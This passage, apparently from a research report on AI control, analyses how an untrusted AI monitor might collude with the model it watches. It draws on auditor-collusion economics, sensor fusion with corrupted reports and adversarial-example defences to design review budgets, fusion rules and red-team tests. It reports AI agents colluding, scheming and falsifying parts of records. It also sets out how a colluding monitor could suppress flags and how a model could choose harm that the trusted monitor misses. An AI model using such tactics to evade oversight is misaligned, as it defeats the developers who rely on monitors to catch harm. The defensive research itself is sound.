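| Committee votes on unfamiliar subjects | 1.00 | Rose and colleagues |
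| Blackjack with secret signals | 0.99 to 1.00 | Rose and colleagues |
| Six new kinds of scenario | 0.79 to 0.85 | *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* |
| Agents judging each other's work, with no instruction to collude | 0.73 | Rose and colleagues |

In the blackjack games, one player counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the agents had invented. Without examples of such codes, Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell these games from honest ones. With examples from the committee scenarios, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs.

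The methods were much less useful in practice on the new scenarios. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive runs. When *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* pooled the different kinds of scenarios, the detection rate was only 17% to 23%.

Even those figures are uncertain, because the test had at most 36 honest runs. One per cent of 36 is less than one run, so the threshold allowed no false alarms. Finding no false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 8%. Even a true rate of 1% would mean 100 false alarms in every 10,000 honest runs.

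No method was best on every task. Rose and colleagues argue that probably none is best in general, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations show it. One of their methods assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding, but a developer wouldn't normally know the number.

When the agents had no instruction to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance. The probes may have partly learned to recognize a model following an instruction to collude. Rose and colleagues also cite a follow-up by Das and colleagues in which agents had information about the monitoring. The probes still ranked collusive runs above honest ones fairly well, but the detection rate at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. A red team that tests a probe only on models it has instructed to collude, and hasn't told about the probe, could therefore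 greatly overestimate how well it would catch agents like those of July.

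## Company auditors who may side with the manager

We can work out when two AI models would gain from colluding, even though it is hard to measure how likely they are to do it. Economists have done this for supervisors and the people they supervise since a 1986 paper by Tirole. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) has the model closest to combined monitoring, because it includes one auditor who may collude and another who never does.

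### The players and the order of moves

In the model, shareholders own a company and hire a manager who knows something they don't, such as how productive he is. They can use two kinds of auditor to find out. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager. An external auditor charges for her work and never colludes. An audit may fail to reveal the truth.

*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) uses a simpler model of the same type, with only the internal auditor. Profit depends on the manager's ability plus his effort, and the owner sees only the total. An able manager can pretend to be less able, meet an easy target with little effort and collect the pay for meeting it. To get him to accept a harder target, the owner must pay him extra, which economists call an information rent.

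A later draft, Suzuki (2012), in *Collusive Supervision, Shading, and Efficient Organization Design*, gives the order of moves:

1. The manager learns his own ability.
2. The owner offers contracts to the manager and the auditor.
3. The auditor either finds proof of the manager's ability or finds nothing.
4. The manager may offer the auditor money to hide the proof.
5. The auditor reports, the manager does his work, and the owner pays them both.

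The auditor can hide proof but can't forge it, so she can't frame the manager. A bribe is worth less to her than it costs him, because secret payments are awkward to arrange. If he pays t, she benefits by only k × t, where k lies between 0 and 1. Proof of his ability would cost an able manager his whole rent, U, so he will pay up to U for silence. The owner therefore has to promise the auditor at least k × U for the proof. If the auditor finds proof with probability p, an able manager costs the owner on average:

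(1 − p) × U + p × k × U

Suppose the rent is 100 and the auditor finds proof 60% of the time. If half of any bribe is lost before it reaches the auditor, the owner gives up 40 + 30 = 70 on average. If nothing is lost, he gives up 40 + 60 = 100, the same as with no auditor, and this is true however often the auditor finds proof.

### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

Kofman and Lawarree found that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability, the most he can be made to lose, is high. A report has little effect on a manager with nothing to lose. They also found that the penalty should not be as high as possible, because raising it raises the bribe the manager may offer, and therefore the cost of preventing collusion.

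For example, a manager who would lose 100 if the auditor reported him will pay up to 100 for her silence. If the owner adds a fine of 300, the manager will pay up to 400, and the reward for an honest report has to match that. The owner might give the auditor the fine as her reward, but he can't do this with a prison sentence or a ruined reputation. Similarly, according to Kofman's abstract for the working-paper version, maximum deterrence isn't optimal when liability grows without limit and part of the punishment can't be transferred. Even with unlimited punishments and free audits, the company in the model produces less than it ideally would.

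This problem arises when the person who triggers the penalty can be bribed. If an honest external auditor triggers it, the manager has nobody to bribe, so a higher fine makes misconduct less attractive.

Which offence the penalty punishes also matters. A manager can bribe the auditor to escape a penalty for poor performance, but not to escape a penalty for the bribe itself. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) modelled the downside of collusion as the risk of later detection, and their model supports audit reforms that penalise chief executives for audit fraud.

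### How often an honest auditor must look

The following example is an illustration and not Kofman and Lawarree's model. Collusion gains the manager and the internal auditor 100 between them. Exposure costs them 400, and they keep the 100 either way. An honest external auditor looks at a random share of cases, q, and exposes collusion half the time she looks. The pair's average result is:

100 − q × 0.5 × 400 = 100 − 200q

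This reaches zero when q is 0.5, so collusion stops paying once she looks into at least half of all cases. If exposure also took away the 100, she would need to look into only 40%. Doubling the cost of exposure to 800 would cut the share she needs to look into from 50% to 25%, which is why owners like large fines when audits are expensive.

A less able auditor has to check more often, and below a certain level of ability no amount of checking is enough. The table includes the trusted monitor's detection rates from the earlier worked example: 78% on the harmful actions it judges well, 2% on those it judges badly and 40% on average.

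| Chance that a look exposes collusion | Share of cases she must look at | Pair's average result if she always looks |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 32% | −212 |
| 50% | 50% | −100 |
| 40% | 62.5% | −60 |
| 25% | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | No share is enough | +92 |

An owner who knew only the 40% average would have the auditor check 62.5% of cases and expect collusion to stop. But a pair that could choose its misconduct would choose the kind she recognises 2% of the time and gain 95 on average. Even if she checked every case, exposure would have to cost the pair 5,000 to deter them. Random checks therefore leave the weakest link in place and help only as far as the honest checker can recognise the worst misconduct the pair might choose.

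The pair also has to know roughly how often she checks, or the checks can't influence its decision. An owner can safely announce the rate as long as he keeps secret which cases she will choose.

### When every auditor can be bribed

A company may have no honest auditor to send. Tax authorities, for example, may be unable to show their files to outsiders. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) asked in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* whether two corruptible auditors could keep each other honest.

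Two auditors can keep each other honest if the owner sends both at once. Suppose the manager has a rent of 100 to protect, so he can offer each auditor at most 50. If their reports differ, the owner rewards the honest auditor and punishes the liar. If the reward and the penalty are each slightly above 50, each auditor does best by being honest, whatever the other does. When the other is honest, the penalty for lying exceeds the bribe, and when the other lies, the reward for exposing the lie exceeds it.

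Two auditors are expensive, so the owner may want to send the second only some of the time. The scheme then fails if neither auditor knows who went first. Suppose the owner sends a second auditor half the time and offers the largest reward the model allows, 100. An auditor who expects the other to take the bribe will accept anything above 33, and the manager can afford to pay each up to 67. Even an unlimited penalty wouldn't help, because when both take the bribe, nobody exposes them and neither pays it. An honest outcome is also possible, but both auditors earn more by colluding.

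Always telling the second auditor her position doesn't work either, because the manager can buy her silence by matching the reward and pay the first auditor almost nothing. In the 1996 paper's solution, the owner tells her only sometimes. A second auditor who knows her position also knows that the first one has lied, so she will demand as much as she would be rewarded for exposing him. The manager can't afford that on top of what he has already paid. If the owner tells her half the time, a reward of 85 and a penalty of 220 are enough in this example.

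*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) applies a related idea to criminal investigations. The person in charge can make bribery harder by randomising what the monitor stands to gain and telling only the monitor the result. Whether this is the best policy depends on what private information the parties already have.

Both schemes assume that each auditor cares about her own payoff. The 1996 scheme also requires the owner to keep the auditors from communicating, and Kofman and Lawarree note that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. The 1996 scheme is poorly suited to two copies of an AI model, because they may be able to predict each other without communicating, and if they share an aim, neither gains anything it values by exposing the other.

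### Internal, external or both

Khalil and Lawarree studied owners who can't commit in advance to auditing. They found that an auditor can be useless if the manager can compromise her independence fairly easily. In that case, even very heavy penalties for fraud don't make auditing worthwhile, and the owner needs an independent outside auditor.

But outsiders usually know less. Suzuki's 2011 paper describes Japanese company auditors, who have access to much inside information but whose independence from management is doubtful. Firms such as Toyota and Canon kept this system and tried to improve it.

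In Suzuki (2025), *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency*, the choice between an internal auditor, an external one or both depends on their accuracy, how easily each colludes, their fixed costs and how much "shading" each faces. Shading is retaliation by someone who feels cheated of what they were due. In the paper's 2012 draft, the manager or the owner may punish the auditor for a report that left them worse off. An auditor who must keep working with the manager may therefore have a reason to keep quiet even without a bribe.

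The formula from the 2011 model gives a rough idea of how accuracy and honesty trade off. Suppose that half of all managers are able and that each able one has a rent of 100, so an owner with no auditor gives up 50 on average. An internal auditor finds proof 80% of the time, and an honest external one finds it 50% of the time. If a bribe keeps 90% of its value, the owner gives up 46 with the internal auditor and 25 with the external one, who is then the better choice if her fee is below 21. If a bribe keeps only 30% of its value, the internal auditor brings the figure down to 22, and the external auditor isn't worth hiring in her place even for free. (This ignores shading, and it holds the manager's target fixed, which the full model doesn't.)

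More audits by a corruptible auditor are not a cheap substitute for honest ones. Bizzotto and De Chiara (2022), in *Frequent audits and honest audits*, found that the more often a regulator has an auditor inspect a firm, the larger the incentives needed to keep the auditor honest. They also found that tolerating some collusion can encourage firms to invest beforehand.

In Kessler's model in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (2004), the frequency of audits makes no difference if the parties can only conceal evidence. If they can falsify it, the owner benefits from audits that are frequent as well as accurate. AI monitoring may belong to the second, harder case, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of the record in July 2026.

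### Keeping up the checks

If random checks work, the auditor finds nothing, and the owner is tempted to skip them to save the fee. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that once a contract has led the manager to reveal what he knows, a costly audit no longer serves the owner's interest. An outsider would also find it extremely hard to tell whether the owner was keeping to a random policy, because a month without audits might just be chance.

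If the owner can't commit to auditing, the contract has to give him a reason to audit and the manager a reason to comply. In Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment*, audits are then more likely than under a binding promise. In Suzuki's 2011 model, the owner can't avoid acting on what the auditor reveals. When the auditor finds nothing, the owner sets less able managers an even lower target than he would with no auditor, to limit the bribe an able manager could offer. The better informed the auditor is, the lower that target falls.

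The best evidence that such checks can work outside a model comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment there. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck a random sample of their reports. In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy.

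The auditors became more truthful, and far fewer plants received false reports of compliance. The reform also led the plants to cut their emissions. But Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so these results can't show how much the random rechecks contributed.

### What applies to AI monitors

In combined monitoring, the untrusted monitor resembles the internal auditor. The trusted monitor is honest like the external auditor, but it is cheap enough to run on everything and often doesn't understand what it reads. People who review a random sample are closer to the external auditor because they are expensive and usually more capable.

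An independent random check helps here too. In the illustration, an honest reviewer who looks at half of all cases and recognises half of the harm in them will find a quarter of all the harm, whatever the pair wants and whether or not it fears exposure. The reviewer still has to draw the cases in secret and see accurate records of them.

Deterrence is less certain to carry over, because it depends on the pair losing something it values. A developer can retrain a model, withdraw it or shut it down, but nobody knows how much these would deter a given model. One that expects to be replaced soon may have little to lose, like the July agents that volunteered for risky experiments when their budgets were almost gone. A penalty might also come too late to matter if a single success would achieve everything the model wanted.

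The penalty for exposure would have to be large even if models responded to penalties exactly as the example assumes. If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a week and its staff can review 50 of them, chosen at random, each action has a 0.5% chance of review. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they review, a harmful action has a 0.25% chance of exposure. The penalty would then have to be 40,000, or 400 times what the pair gained. A scheme that needed many harmful actions would be more likely to be exposed, since any of them could end up in the sample.

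If a copy shares the monitored model's aims, it would keep quiet without a bribe, so the developer would have no bribe to outbid. A model without such aims might respond to incentives much as the auditors do, and self-interest explained much of the July agents' cooperation.

The penalty result may hold even without bribes. Suppose a developer announces that it will withdraw any model it catches scheming. If the monitor is a copy of the monitored model, reporting the scheming would get the monitor withdrawn too, so a harsher penalty gives it more reason to stay silent. The developer could weaken this motive by using a monitor from another model family, whose future doesn't depend on what happens to the monitored model.

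Fear of dismissal is just as doubtful a safeguard. An auditor may worry that one false report will harm her job and reputation, but a monitor might not see being replaced as a personal loss. However, developers have one advantage over shareholders, because one proven case of collusion is evidence about every copy of the model. They can stop relying on all the copies at once and have an honest reviewer recheck the stored records.

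A red team testing such a system should know how often people review cases at random but not which cases they will choose, since an adaptive attacker could learn the rate over time. The test should credit reviewers only with the harmful actions they find, not with attacks that the testers thought too risky to try, because human testers may avoid a gamble that a model with nothing to lose would take.

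## Combining reports when some may be false

An owner with two auditors has to decide what to do when only one reports a problem. Engineers have faced the same decision in sensor networks for decades, and they have worked out how much weight to give a report that may be deliberately false.

### The fusion problem

In a sensor network, several devices monitor for the same thing, such as an aircraft or a radio transmission. Each sends a report to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. To save power and bandwidth, a sensor often sends a single bit, 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The fusion centre doesn't receive the sensors' raw measurements, so it has to base its decision on their reports and their known usual accuracy.

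The simplest fusion rules count flags. In general, the centre acts if at least k of n sensors raise a flag. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025), a thesis based on research from about 2014 to 2016, describes this rule. With two monitors, k = 1 means that either flag is enough and k = 2 means that both must flag. Counting works well for identical sensors but wastes information when one monitor catches 40% of harmful actions and the other catches 90%.

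Chair and Varshney solved the problem for unequal sensors in 1986. Their rule gives each report a weight, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless:

weight of a flag = ln(detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

weight of silence = ln((1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate))

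Suppose both monitors in the worked example flag 2% of harmless actions. A flag from the weak monitor then adds ln(0.40 ÷ 0.02) = 3.00, and its silence subtracts 0.49. A flag from the strong monitor adds 3.81, and its silence subtracts 2.28. The strong monitor's silence is good evidence that an action is harmless because it rarely misses harm when it reports truthfully, while the weak monitor's silence is weak evidence because it misses most harm.

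The threshold depends on how common harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs:

threshold = ln(odds against harm × cost of a needless review ÷ cost of a miss)

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for review is ln(999 ÷ 100) = 2.30. When only the weak monitor flags an action, the sum is 0.71 (3.00 − 2.28, with both terms rounded). This is below the threshold, so the strong monitor's failure to flag the action overrides the weak monitor's flag, and nobody reviews it.

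The rule minimises the average loss from mistakes only if its inputs are right. Kallas notes that the fusion centre needs to have each sensor's accuracy, the loss from each kind of mistake and the probability that the signal is present in advance. Adding the weights is also valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, which the experiments on shared mistakes give reason to doubt.

### Discounting a report that may be a lie

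*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) extended the calculation to sensors that an attacker may have corrupted. The fusion centre has only the probability that a given sensor is honest. It calculates how likely the report would be from an honest sensor and from a corrupted one, then averages the two, weighting each by the probability that the sensor is of that kind.

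Suppose there is an even chance that the strong monitor colludes. If it does, it stays silent on every harmful action but still flags 2% of harmless ones, so that it looks normal. The chance that it stays silent on a harmful action is then:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

Its silence now subtracts only 0.58, because ln(0.55 ÷ 0.98) = −0.58. Its flags still add 3.11, down from 3.81. The doubt weakens its silence more than its flags because a colluding monitor has a reason to hide harm but not to reveal it.

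| Reports | Sum if the developer assumes honesty | Sum if collusion has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 6.80 | 6.11 |
| Only the strong monitor flags | 3.32 | 2.62 |
| Only the weak monitor flags | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| Neither flags | −2.77 | −1.07 |

With the threshold at 2.30, a flag from either monitor leads to a review, so the veto disappears. The pair catches at least 40% of harmful actions even if the strong monitor colludes. Under the assumption of honesty, a colluding strong monitor would have reduced the catch rate to zero, and the developer would have been better off using the weak monitor alone.

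However, this happens only when the developer is quite suspicious. In the example, the veto lasts until the estimated chance of collusion reaches about 43%. A developer who put it at 10% would follow the rule correctly and still have no protection if the monitor colluded. This is because the rule minimises the average loss over both possibilities and guarantees nothing about the worse one.

A monitor's past reports can change the estimated probability that it is colluding. Abrardo and colleagues assumed that a sensor stays honest or corrupted throughout the observation period, so its past reports help to show which it is. Suppose reviewers find a harmful action in a random sample that the strong monitor did not report. An honest monitor would miss such an action 10% of the time, and a colluding one would never report it, so this one case raises the estimated probability of collusion from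 10% to 53%, which is enough to end the veto. The estimate should rise less if honest monitors also find that kind of action hard to detect. It is risky to infer that a monitor is honest because it reported some harmful actions, since a colluding monitor could report a few to keep the developer's trust.

### Three rules under one audit budget

In practice, the audit budget often determines the threshold. The standard engineering method, which Kallas presents as the Neyman-Pearson rule, is to cap the false alarm rate and catch as much harm as possible within that limit. This doesn't require knowing how common harm is or how harmful a miss would be.

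This example uses the earlier week of 10,000 harmless actions and 50 reviews. It assumes that harmful actions are too few to affect the workload and that reviewers recognise any harm they look at. When a rule flags more than 50 actions, the reviewers choose which ones to review at random, except under the weighted sum, where they start with the highest sums. The weighted sum in the table uses the weights for an honest strong monitor.

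| Rule | False alarms a week | Flagged: honest / colluding | Found with 50 reviews: honest / colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag suffices | 396 | 94% / 40% | 12% / 5% |
| Both must flag | 4 | 36% / 0% | 36% / 0% |
| Weighted sum | 200 | 90% / 0% | 49% / 0% |
| Weak monitor alone | 200 | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% |

With unlimited reviews, the either-flag rule is best in both cases. With 50 reviews and an honest pair, it finds only 12% of harmful actions, because reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. The weighted sum finds four times as many. But reviewers then spend all their time on actions that the strong monitor has flagged, and if that monitor colludes, none of those actions are harmful.

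Adjusting the weights for a 50% chance of collusion doesn't help here. A lone flag from the strong monitor still has a slightly higher sum than one from the weak monitor (2.62 against 2.42), so the 196 false alarms flagged only by the strong monitor still come first. The order changes only when the estimated chance of collusion passes 56%.

The developer can do better by splitting the review budget. If 25 reviews go to the actions with the highest sums and 25 go to randomly chosen actions that only the weak monitor flagged, the pair finds 42% of harmful actions when the strong monitor is honest and 5% when it colludes. This worst-case rate is as good as the either-flag rule's, and splitting the budget lowers detection by much less when the strong monitor is honest.

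The split also protects against a monitor that misuses its flags. Under the either-flag rule, a colluding monitor could flag every harmless action to hide the weak monitor's warnings, and random review would then find only 0.2% of harmful actions. A developer would notice that, but might not notice a gradual rise in flags. This tactic doesn't work against the reserved reviews, because each harmless action the colluding monitor flags is removed from the pool of actions that only the weak monitor flagged, which makes the harmful ones left there easier to find.

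### When half the sensors lie

The best-known result in this field sets a limit on what any fusion rule can do. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) showed that an attacker who controls half of a network's sensors can make its fusion centre blind. A blind fusion centre gets no information from the reports, so it can only guess from how common the signal is.

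The proof takes a few lines. Let every sensor have detection rate d and false alarm rate f, and let the attacker control a share a of them. The attacker's sensors always report the opposite of what they observe. If the signal is present, the chance that a sensor picked at random raises a flag is:

(1 − a) × d + a × (1 − d)

If the signal is absent, the chance is:

(1 − a) × f + a × (1 − f)

The reports are useful only if these two chances differ. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

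(1 − 2a) × (d − f)

This is zero when a = 0.5. For example, suppose each sensor detects 80% of signals and raises false alarms 10% of the time. If the attacker controls 40% of the sensors, a sensor flags with probability 56% when the signal is there and 42% when it isn't, so a large network can still detect the signal. At 50%, both figures are 50%, and no rule can determine from the reports whether the signal is there, however many sensors there are.

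The proof assumes that the fusion centre has no information about which sensors the attacker controls. It has to give every sensor the same chance a of reporting falsely, and when a is one half, the honest reports cancel against the false ones. A developer who pairs a trusted monitor with an untrusted one knows which of them might report falsely, so the proof doesn't apply to the pair, even though one monitor in two is half. The trusted monitor's flag keeps its weight of 3.00 whatever the other monitor reports, provided that the fusion rule doesn't let the other monitor overrule it.

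The type of lie also matters. Half is enough only if the compromised sensors lie in both directions, hiding real signals and inventing false ones. Suppose they hide a signal with probability h and invent one with probability v. The difference between the two chances is then:

(1 − a × (h + v)) × (d − f)

If the sensors only hide signals, h is 1 and v is 0, and the difference reaches zero only when a = 1. An attacker that only suppresses flags therefore has to control every sensor. Colluding monitors also only suppress flags, so a group keeps some ability to detect harm as long as one monitor is honest and can recognize the harm.

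That last condition is the pair's weak point. The trusted monitor in the worked example catches 2% of the kind of harmful action it judges badly. If it also flags 2% of harmless actions, its flag has a weight of ln(0.02 ÷ 0.02) = 0. Reviewing 50 of its flags would find 0.5% of those harmful actions, the same as reviewing 50 actions chosen without a monitor. The pair is then blind in the same sense as the network, even though only one monitor is giving false reports, because the trusted monitor's flags don't help distinguish these harmful actions from harmless ones.

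The proof also assumes that all sensors are equally accurate, that their observations are independent, and that each compromised sensor acts alone on what it has observed. These assumptions don't fit combined monitoring either. Kailkhura and colleagues left collusion between sensors for future research. A monitor that colludes with the model it watches could be better informed than the compromised sensors in the proof, because the model may be able to signal which of its actions are harmful.

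### When the defender must guess the strategy

So far the defender has known how compromised sensors behave, but not which ones are compromised. Knowing how they behave greatly affects the results. Abrardo and colleagues simulated small networks in which the fusion centre was given the rate at which compromised sensors falsify their reports. The table gives the error rate of the best possible fusion rule in one setting, where ten sensors each made ten reports.

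| What the fusion centre knows | Compromised sensors always lie | They lie half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor has a 40% chance of being compromised | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| Exactly four of the ten are compromised | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Constant lying did the most damage when the centre knew only the 40% chance, but it was the attackers' least effective option when the centre knew the exact number. The centre could then work out which sensors were lying and reverse their reports, which made a consistent liar as useful as an honest sensor. A sensor that lies half the time provides no information, whether or not its reports are reversed.

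For the same reason, Abrardo and colleagues argue against the usual practice of identifying suspicious sensors and discarding their reports. A suspicious sensor's report may still be informative. Likewise, in the example with two monitors, the developer should keep using the strong monitor's flags and give less weight to the absence of a flag, rather than switching the monitor off.

Discarding suspect reports can still be much better than keeping them all. Kallas simulated 100 sensors, 46 of them compromised and always lying, with honest sensors that were right 80% of the time. A plain majority vote was wrong about 27% of the time. Removing sensors that often disagreed with the majority reduced this to 19.8%, and using a finer measure of each sensor's reliability reduced it to 13.8%.

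A defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy has to guess it. Kallas treats this as a game in which the fusion centre picks a lying rate to plan for and the attackers pick the rate they actually use, without either side knowing the other's choice. In some settings, each side has one best rate. In others, such as when exactly eight of 20 sensors are compromised, no pair of fixed rates is best for both sides, and each does best by choosing its rate at random with the right probabilities.

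Kailkhura and colleagues examined what happens when only the attacker knows the other side's strategy. If the fusion centre uses a fixed majority vote, the best attack may be to hide signals, invent them or do both, depending on the setting. If the centre knows the attack and responds with the best rule, doing both is always the strongest attack for anyone who controls less than half the network. So a defender who uses a fixed rule can't assume that doing both is the attack to test.

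They also considered an attacker that doesn't know the fusion rule. It can only try to make each single report wrong as often as possible, and the best way to do this depends on how common the signal is. Suppose sensors detect 80% of signals and raise false alarms in 10% of cases where there is no signal. If the signal is present half the time, the attacker should both hide signals and raise false alarms, but if it is present 90% of the time, the attacker should only hide signals. By the same formula, if the signal appeared once in 1,000 cases, the attacker should only raise false alarms.

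That strategy would be absurd for a monitor whose goal is to let harm go unnoticed. The formula produces it because these papers score an attack by the total error rate, and when harm is rare, nearly all possible errors are false alarms. Developers should therefore be careful about using results that minimise total error. A more relevant measure is the share of harmful actions that gets past a fixed audit budget.

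In *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) recommend that a defender who knows only an upper limit on the compromised share of a network design for that limit. In a large network, the error rate then falls at least as fast as it would if the attacker had compromised the maximum share. For a single untrusted monitor whose honesty nobody can vouch for, the limit is certain collusion, so a developer who designs for it gives no weight to the monitor's failure to raise an alarm.

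### Combined defences for image classifiers

Sensor theory describes attackers with simple strategies, such as lying at a fixed rate. In research on image classifiers, skilled people attacked combined defences with full knowledge of how those defences worked. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong answer. No single defence worked well, so researchers tried combining several.

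*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations. The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle a subset of the categories, and treats the image as suspect when they disagree. For the third, He and colleagues extended the either-flag rule to three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, flagging an image if any one of them did.

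They measured each defence by how much an attacker had to change an image to get past it. The measure adds up the squared changes to all pixels and takes the square root.

| Defence | Images | Change needed with no defence | With the strongest part alone | With the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
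| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Any of three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks succeeded on every image in the combined tests. The combinations made the attacker's task somewhat harder than with no defence, but He and colleagues judged the changes to the images still very small, and too small to see in the photographs. On photographs, the full squeezing system was easier to get past than colour reduction alone.

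The designers of feature squeezing had reported an accuracy of 99.74% against what He and colleagues call a static adversary, which uses existing attacks and doesn't know about the defence. The new tests used adaptive attackers, which accounts for the large gap between the two results.

He and colleagues also checked how often an image made to fool one of the three detectors fooled the others, and found rates from 18% to 96%. One detector was fooled by 96% and 92% of the images made for the other two, so it added almost nothing to them. Images made to fool that detector fooled the others much less often, 21% and 18% of the time. An attacker that aimed at all three at once still succeeded, so partly separate weaknesses didn't protect the combination.

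This supports the weakest-link argument only by loose analogy. These attackers could compute exactly how each small change to an image would affect every part of the defence, and they could try as often as they liked. A monitored model usually can't do either with its monitors. It also has to achieve something harmful, which limits its choices more than changing a few pixels does. But if the untrusted monitor colludes, the monitored model has only one detector left to get past.

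### Tests that were still too weak

He and colleagues concluded that researchers should test defences against strong adaptive attackers, meaning attackers that know how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

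Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that covered different ideas, and reported on all thirteen rather than only the ones that failed. The designers had run adaptive tests on almost all of them. Even so, the new attacks reduced every classifier's accuracy to well below what its designers had claimed, and most of the defences gave no added protection. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of each defence, and all but one group, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

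The designers' tests had mostly failed for ordinary reasons. Many reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. Finding and attacking the one or two parts that mattered was often enough to break a complicated defence, and Tramèr and colleagues list this method for six of the thirteen defences.

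By 2020, adaptive testing had become the expected practice, and readers could no longer learn much from the word "adaptive" in a paper. They had to ask whether the testers had studied this particular defence and worked hard to break it. Tramèr and colleagues thought that such attacks couldn't be automated, because each defence needed its own. They claimed that the evidence for the thirteen defences was too weak, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. The same doubt applies when a company tests its own monitors and reports that an informed red team failed, but doesn't describe what the red team tried.

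### Should the red team know the fusion rule?

The argument against telling the red team the rule is that a real model may not know it, as the July agents' wrong guesses about a scorer show. A model that doesn't know whether one flag is enough may hold back from actions it could get away with, or may have to experiment and risk exposure each time. Since one proven case is evidence about every copy of the model, even a few weeks of uncertainty could be valuable. A test that reveals the rule leaves out this protection and may lead the developer to reject a system that would have worked.

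But how much the secret protects depends on the rule. If both monitors must flag an action, or if the strong monitor can veto the weak one, a model with a colluding monitor can do anything without setting off a review, and only not knowing this holds it back. Under the either-flag rule, it still has to avoid the actions that the weak monitor judges well, whether it knows the rule or not. Secrecy therefore adds most to the first two rules, which guarantee the least. It adds little against a model that chooses harm the weak monitor can't recognise, because that works under every rule in the comparison.

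A secret rule may also not stay secret. It stays in use for months, several people have to know it, and it exists in code and documents that the company's own agents may be able to read. An untrusted monitor might also infer parts of it from which of its flags lead to a review. The developer would probably not find out, since a model that meant to use the rule would have no reason to reveal that it knew it. The developer would then keep relying on test results that were no longer valid because they depended on the rule being secret.

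Attackers may not need to know the details of the system. He et al. gave their attackers full knowledge for simplicity, but noted that attacks in earlier work had often succeeded with less, because an input that fools one model tends to fool similar ones. A monitored model has a similar advantage if it can run a copy of the untrusted monitor or is itself a copy.

Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago by assuming that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. A key is a better secret than a design because its owner can easily replace it after a leak. In combined monitoring, the closest thing to a key is the random choice of which actions people review, because the developer can make a new draw every day and a leaked list is useless the day after. The fusion rule and the thresholds are part of the design, which the enemy is assumed to know. A developer who wants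 some uncertainty in the threshold too can vary it at random, tell the red team the range and the probabilities, and keep only the individual draws secret.

A company that has the resources for two tests can run one in which the red team knows the rule and one in which it doesn't. If the red team gets 15% of its harmful actions past the monitors without knowing the rule and 60% when it knows it, then 45 percentage points of the apparent protection depend on keeping the rule secret. The 15% figure may be the better forecast for the next month, but only the 60% figure still applies if the rule leaks.

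The attackers of image classifiers knew the design and could also measure the effect of each tiny change before committing to it. A developer can tell the red team the rule without also letting it measure changes in this way. Whether a monitored model could rehearse against its monitors depends on what the model can access. A developer who is unsure can run a separate test, giving the red team a copy of the trusted monitor to practise on and seeing how much its results improve.

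## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A red team that knows the fusion rule still has to decide when to attack, and so does a monitored model. If a model does harm once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably show no harm, but a company whose agents perform a million tasks should expect about ten cases. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people now use language models so much that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

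### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a model fails at rate p and that a tester runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean tests.

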